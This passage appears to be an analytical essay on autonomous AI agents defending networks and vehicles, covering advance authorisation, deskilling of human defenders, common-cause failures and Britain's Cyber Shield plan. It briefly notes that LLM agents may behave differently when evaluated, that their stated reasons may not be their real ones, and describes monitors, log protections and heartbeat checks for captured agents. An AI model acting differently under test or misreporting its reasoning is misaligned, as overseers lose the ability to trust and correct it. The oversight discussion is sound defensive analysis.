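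In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, for instance when its malware makes contact from inside the target. According to Martin, Chismon holds that defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

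In an office network, an agent that isolates a computer and then sees no further attack cannot easily tell whether it stopped an intruder or disconnected an innocent user. An agent in a vehicle can get better feedback, because it can check whether the brakes respond and the engine is cool. These checks show whether the vehicle works, but not whether the malware is gone.

Chismon says that agentic defence is not ready to be relied on, and that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is still an unsolved problem. He suggests starting automation with tasks such as summarising threat reports for analysts, and judging other tasks by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The NCSC is itself building Cyber Shield, which is meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

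### Authorising action in advance

An organisation can keep the decision with a person and still act quickly if that person decides beforehand. CISA moved towards this approach after responding to numerous intrusions in which attackers used LLM-driven hacking tools. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that these tools make attacks faster and more numerous but use the same methods as before. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the agency is urging tighter access controls and advance authorisation. AIAIAI.FYI's *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026) reports that the advice includes rehearsing responses and naming the system owners who can contain an incident.

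Advance authorisation would also help against older automated attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware. According to MalwareTech, WannaCry spread between networks by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

Naming system owners gives authority to people. Giving that authority to software is a further step, which the hospital might take for only some actions. The entries in this table are invented and draw on Chismon's five tests.

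| Action | Why it is more or less risky | Authority agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Block one unfamiliar outside address | Affects little and is easy to undo | The agent acts, and the block expires after 15 minutes |
| Isolate an office computer | Interrupts one person's work | The agent acts, on no more than three computers at once, and tells the duty engineer |
| Isolate the password server | Locks out every doctor | The duty engineer decides; if nobody answers within five minutes, the agent may block only the server's outside connections |
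| Delete logs or backups | Cannot be undone | A person must always approve |

This partly addresses both concerns. The agent can act in seconds, as Kott wants, and a named person has weighed the risk and can answer for it, as Chismon wants. The third row also specifies what happens when nobody replies, which Blue-17 had to decide for itself.

Advance authorisation still has a gap, because the person approves a type of action without seeing the case in which the agent will use it. If the hospital moves its pharmacy system onto an "office computer", the second row permits something dangerous. The owner therefore has to review the rules whenever the system changes, and rehearse them. A rule that depends on the agent's own confidence is also risky, because an agent that is confident but wrong will still satisfy it.

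Someone must be responsible when an authorised action goes wrong. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, incomplete logs can make it hard to tell which one caused an error. A signed list of authorised actions helps show whether an agent broke its rules or its owner approved bad ones, but it does not determine legal liability. Kott's book places some uses of these agents in a grey zone of existing policy.

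### Trust as a question of evidence

How much authority an agent should have depends on how well its owner can predict its behaviour. In 2019, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Tom McCutcheon and Luciano Floridi argued that trust in AI for cyber security is unwarranted because attackers can manipulate AI systems in ways that are hard to notice. By trust they meant delegating a task without supervising it. They recommended that owners rely on the AI but keep control over it by developing the model in-house, training it against simulated attacks, and continuously comparing its behaviour with that of a clone kept in a safe environment. A growing difference between the two could reveal tampering.

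Kott expects users to trust the agent gradually, as they watch it do the right things for the right reasons. His view is closer to reliance with control than it sounds, since he would also have supervisors keep monitoring the agent and adjusting its constraints. A more serious, practical objection to reliance with control is that nobody can compare an isolated vehicle's agent with its clone until contact returns. For the length of the mission, the owner has delegated without supervision, which is trust by the 2019 definition. The limits enforced on board are the only control left, so the owner needs good evidence before the vehicle departs.

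A track record provides such evidence slowly. If harmful errors are independent and each mission has the same chance of one, it takes 299 missions without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its PocketAgents trials, but by the same calculation its true failure rate could be as high as 39%. A fleet of 1,000 vans could complete 3,000 missions in three days, but few would include an attack, so they would show how rarely the agent interferes without cause and almost nothing about how well it defends. Any update or further learning might also make the earlier record irrelevant.

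Testers can add the missing attacks, but only those they think of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that LLM agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and consider current methods so incomplete that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible.

An agent's explanations let people check whether it was right for a good reason or by luck. An LLM's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the owner should compare them with independent records. PocketAgents makes this easier by saving every search, so people can see what evidence the model had before it requested a block. The Five Eyes agencies want several independent monitors to compare an agent's reports with the system's logs, and they want the agent to have no permission to alter those logs.

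Certification would turn this evidence into a formal approval, but an agent that learns may change after the certifier examines it. Certifying the parts that stay fixed, such as the monitor, the list of permitted actions and the stop control, is more realistic. A certifier could show that the truck's agent will never start replacing the fan controller's software when the temperature sensor reads above 100°C. Engineers can prove this claim, though it is much narrower than a claim that the agent will defend the truck well.

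## Over-reliance and the need for outside help

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the harm it can do, but they don't help it defeat an attack that is beyond its abilities. Kott and colleagues consider it risky to rely on resilience by design alone because an agent's abilities are "inevitably limited". Sooner or later, they argue, an attacker will overcome those abilities and the owner will need outside help. Many outsiders might be able to help, so there is a fairly good chance that one will succeed even if most fail.

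The first part of this argument is hard to dispute. If an agent fails in 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, the chance that it has failed at least once is about 52% after seven attacks and 90% after 22. The failure rate may also rise between updates as attackers improve.

The claim about outside helpers is weaker. If ten helpers each had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 89%. But security companies often use the same tools and read the same threat reports, so their failures are not independent. An owner also can't try ten companies in turn while malware spreads. In the article's example, Ms Johnson has no contract with a repairer when her car's agent fails, so the repairer has to learn about the car from scratch or rely on the agent's records. A variety of helpers is most useful for recovery after the attack, while during the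 attack a single helper who already knows the system may be more useful than several who don't.

A more serious objection is that a fallback that needs the link to outside defenders would fail when malware has cut or faked that link, which is the situation the main argument for a built-in agent assumes. However, late help is still useful if the agent can keep the system safe until it arrives. A delivery van stopped at the roadside can wait two hours for an engineer, but a drone over enemy territory may get no help until it returns, and it may not return. Outside help is therefore a real fallback only for systems that have a safe state and can stay in it until help arrives.

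### How reliance weakens the fallback

Outside defenders need to stay good at work that the agent normally does. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation removes the routine practice that prepares people for emergencies. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her warning that people supervising automated systems were "riding on their skills" from earlier manual work, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

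Kott's passenger, who has driven less since buying a self-driving car, has the same problem. Kott uses the example to argue against sudden intervention, but it also weakens his case for outside help, because defenders who rarely handle an intrusion will be out of practice when the agent passes them one it could not stop. A specialist company that responds to incidents for hundreds of clients would stay in practice, at least until most of those clients had agents too.

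*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors. With the least informative checker considered, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. With the most informative one, it catches 99.3% while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice, so its experts lose skill and it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and accepts it because doing so lowers its average costs.

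Those figures are illustrative, and most of the existing measurements come from other professions. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort might explain some of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence contested and notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI.

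Research on pilots is better established. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This is worrying for cyber defence, which consists largely of diagnosis and decisions, but the evidence comes from aviation. For software engineering, which is closer to cyber defence, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry data and self-reports.

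People who still have the skill may also stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

Experts seem less susceptible. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that studies of experts working in their own field found weak automation bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI.

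### Evidence from security teams

Security operations centres are teams that monitor an organisation's networks and investigate alerts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) report in *Humans and Automation* that analysts in these centres have missed, ignored or failed to act on critical alerts. Tilbury and Flowerday link these failures to the growing number of alerts from automated tools, so the cause may be overload as much as misplaced trust.

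Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence from a university's operations centre in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an LLM assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports, then compared its drafts with the reports six analysts filed on 108 alerts.

| What the analysts did with the draft | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Used some or all of its text | 91% |
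| Agreed with its verdict | 67% |
| Kept its recommendation | 69% |
| Deleted its statement of uncertainty | 24% |

The analysts used their own judgement when reviewing what the assistant wrote. For example, the assistant reached no firm conclusion on 15 alerts for a type of connection that looked suspicious. The analysts knew that such connections were ordinary on a network full of students' own devices, so they closed the alerts as harmless. An agent acting alone would not have had this knowledge of the network.

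However, analysts changed the assistant's recommendations only by deleting the proposed action, which they did in 34 cases, and never by adding one. That could mean that the assistant never overlooked a necessary action, or that the analysts didn't notice when it did. The study doesn't show which, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The centre also gave the assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience, who had learned to investigate alerts without it. It is harder to predict how well analysts who had used it from their first day would judge its drafts.

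### Weaker basic security

Reliance on an agent can also make other defences seem a waste of money. Suppose an organisation spends 20 units a year on prompt software updates and strong passwords, which prevent 100 units of damage. It then installs an agent that stops 90% of the same attacks. The older measures now appear to save only 10 units, half their cost, so a finance director might cut them. But if engineers tested the agent on a well-maintained network, it may stop far fewer than 90% of attacks on a neglected one. Designers can make the same mistake by leaving a known flaw in a product because they expect the agent to stop anyone who tries to exploit it.

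This argument about incentives needs evidence from organisations that have installed agents. Many organisations neglect basic security even without an agent to rely on. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit.

### When both protections fail together

A common-cause failure happens when one fault disables several protections at once. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of attacks and outside help fails in 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of attacks (0.1 × 0.2).

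Now suppose that one shared fault disables both in 5% of attacks, while the totals stay at 10% and 20%. In the other 95 of every 100 attacks, the agent fails 5 times and outside help fails 15 times. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that both protections fail in an attack is

0.05 + 0.95 × (5/95) × (15/95) ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%, nearly three times as high as before. Separate tests of the agent and the outside team would not reveal the difference, because each fails as often as it did before. Halving the agent's other failures would reduce the 5.8% only to 5.4%, but halving the shared fault would reduce it to 3.3%. An owner with a good agent may therefore gain more by separating it from the fallback than by improving it.

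| What the agent and outside help share | How both could fail | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The same planted log entry deceives the agent and the outside team's AI assistant | Use a different model, and have people examine the original evidence |
| Supplier | The supplier suspends the owner's account | Arrange a second supplier in advance |
| Update channel | A faulty update crashes the vehicle and the outside team's computers, as CrowdStrike's could have done | Update them on different days and keep an older version offline |
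| Network | Malware cuts the only link | Add a radio that the main computer cannot control |
| Login system | An attacker locks out both the agent and the engineers | Keep emergency credentials offline |
| Specialist staff | One attack hits many clients, and all of them call the same company | Reserve some of the company's time by contract |

Staff shortages are a realistic problem. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that more than 40% of security operations centres are understaffed. A company that can easily help one client may be unable to help fifty on the same day.

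Two AI checks can share a fault even if they run separately. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that an LLM could add new errors when it reviewed its own conclusion with its earlier reasoning still in context. The researchers then built a system in which the same model reviewed each conclusion in a separate context and needed stronger evidence to close an alert. The share of attacks it missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. A separate context may therefore remove some of the shared error, although the stricter evidence requirement probably accounts for part of the improvement. Separating the contexts would not help with an attack that the model fails to recognise in any context.

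### Dependence on AI companies

An agent may depend on outside systems even when its owner thinks of it as built in. For example, the software on a van might collect evidence and carry out actions, but send the evidence to an LLM in a data centre for a decision. If malware cuts the connection, the agent's sensors and controls still work, but it can't decide how to respond. Owners can find out what the agent can do on its own by disconnecting the van from every network and staging an attack.

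The model's supplier can also cause a failure without any attack. For example, suppliers rejected half of the planned PocketAgents trials. Researchers can correct an outdated model name and try again, but there may not be time to do this when a vehicle is under attack.

In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan considers this dependence at national scale. He expects the best AI security tools to come from a few foreign companies. Those companies' prices, safety rules and policies could limit Britain's access, as could another country's export controls. The companies would also process source code and plans of critical systems, so Britain's security would depend partly on how secure they are and who owns them.

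Tuncdogan does not recommend avoiding these companies. He thinks human experts cannot replace the tools, and Britain lacks the computing capacity to build everything itself. He suggests a British-controlled platform that works with many models. It would send less sensitive work to the best commercial models and classified work to models that run locally. If one supplier withdrew, the platform could switch to another. This would reduce dependence on any one company, but all the platform's users would then rely on the same platform.

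Running the model locally removes the need for a connection. Banstola and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model on a small NVIDIA computer inside the operations centre, and no internal data left the university's network. That arrangement would suit an office or perhaps a ship. But their assistant could only read data and write reports, so its success does not show that a model of that size could safely carry out a defence. The owner of a local model still needs someone to supply updates.

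### Britain's Cyber Shield

On 7 July 2026 the NCSC published its plan for Cyber Shield, which could make much of Britain depend on defensive AI agents. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, "red" agents would look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure while "blue" agents defended it in real time. The organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents. The NCSC also wants to scan British networks for exposed weaknesses, share warnings between organisations, and block malicious internet domains nationwide.

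Some of the scanning already happens, but fully autonomous repair does not yet exist. The NCSC says parts of the plan need significant progress in research. The plan has no timetable, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the head of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, wants the system working within five years.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) reports criticism of the plan from people in the security industry. Michael Adjei of Illumio says old equipment and slow updates will prevent many organisations from defending themselves at machine speed, and that the agents might amplify existing weaknesses. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says most organisations attacked today have failed at basics such as enforcing strong passwords, rather than fallen to sophisticated AI attacks. Kevin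 Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on everything the scanners find.

Jepson's point is a good reason to fix the basics first, but not to stop work on agents. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) reports that when the NCSC announced the plan, it had not yet seen an attack on a real system that was autonomous from start to finish. The agency expects such attacks, and Pete Luban of AttackIQ argues that defenders cannot wait for them to mature before adapting.

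Cyber Shield may be more vulnerable to common-cause failure than separate agents would be. Sharing warnings would let one organisation's discovery protect the rest, but a false warning could lead all of them to block a healthy service at once. CPO Magazine expects the project to run on frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. If the blue agents and the people meant to step in when they fail used the same model, one weakness in it could affect both. Local control would limit the damage only if an organisation could delay or refuse a national instruction and keep working without the shared service.

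### Dividing the work

Kott wants a clear protocol for passing responsibility between the agent and a remote centre, but does not specify one. An owner of delivery vans might divide the work as follows.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Familiar malware in a component the van can do without | The agent removes it and reports later |
| Any threat to the brakes or steering | The agent stops the van safely and calls for help |
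| The same malware returns after two repairs | The agent isolates the component and calls for help |
| Unclear evidence, and no immediate danger | The agent asks the centre and keeps watching |
| The agent fails an integrity check or stops reporting | The centre takes over without waiting for a call |

The last row is essential because a captured agent will not send a request for help. A separate chip could send the centre a signed message every minute confirming that the agent has passed its checks. If several in a row failed to arrive, the centre would respond as if the agent had requested help. It would have to allow for tunnels and areas with poor reception, or it would send engineers to vans that had no fault.

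To prevent conflicting actions, only one defender should control each component at a time. The centre could take control with a signed permission that lists the components and expires after ten minutes unless the centre renews it. A simple monitor on the van would reject commands from anyone else. If the connection failed, the permission would expire and control would return to the agent. If the agent were under suspicion, control would go instead to a fixed backup program that could only stop the van and keep it safe. That program should be able to act no matter who is in control.

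The centre also needs limits on what it can order, because an attacker who stole its key could otherwise take over the whole fleet. The monitor could refuse any order to disable a moving van's brakes, and the owner could require a second person to approve any order sent to many vans at once.

When the engineers finish, they should give the agent a signed list of what they changed. Without it, the agent might treat a new password or repair tool as a sign of an intrusion and undo their work. After receiving the list, the agent could spend a trial period only proposing actions, while the engineers check that its proposals take the changes into account.

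A complete handover may also suit analysts. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts, who preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated and showed little desire to share it. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show which arrangement stops more attacks.

### Rehearsing the fallback

Other industries require practice by law. Gan and Gan describe American rules under which nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

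The outside team for a built-in agent could practise on a spare van or a simulator, so that no working van loses its protection. Some exercises should begin with the agent switched off. In others, it should be running but wrong, to test whether the team notices. The team also needs to practise with the main link cut, using only the emergency radio and offline credentials.

The owner needs to know what share of attacks the team can detect without the agent, not just how many exercises the team has completed. Estimating that share accurately takes many tests. If the team detected 15 of 20 staged attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

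Training also has to start before the team needs it. Suppose the team loses 10% of its skill every three months and new training takes a year to have an effect. Gan and Gan calculate that the team must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

A team that has fallen below the minimum can partly compensate by investigating weaker signs of attack. In Gan and Gan's model, accepting false alarms on 20% of harmless items instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% when the checker first fails. This is reasonable if the team only investigates the extra alarms, but disconnecting something each time could do more harm than the attack.
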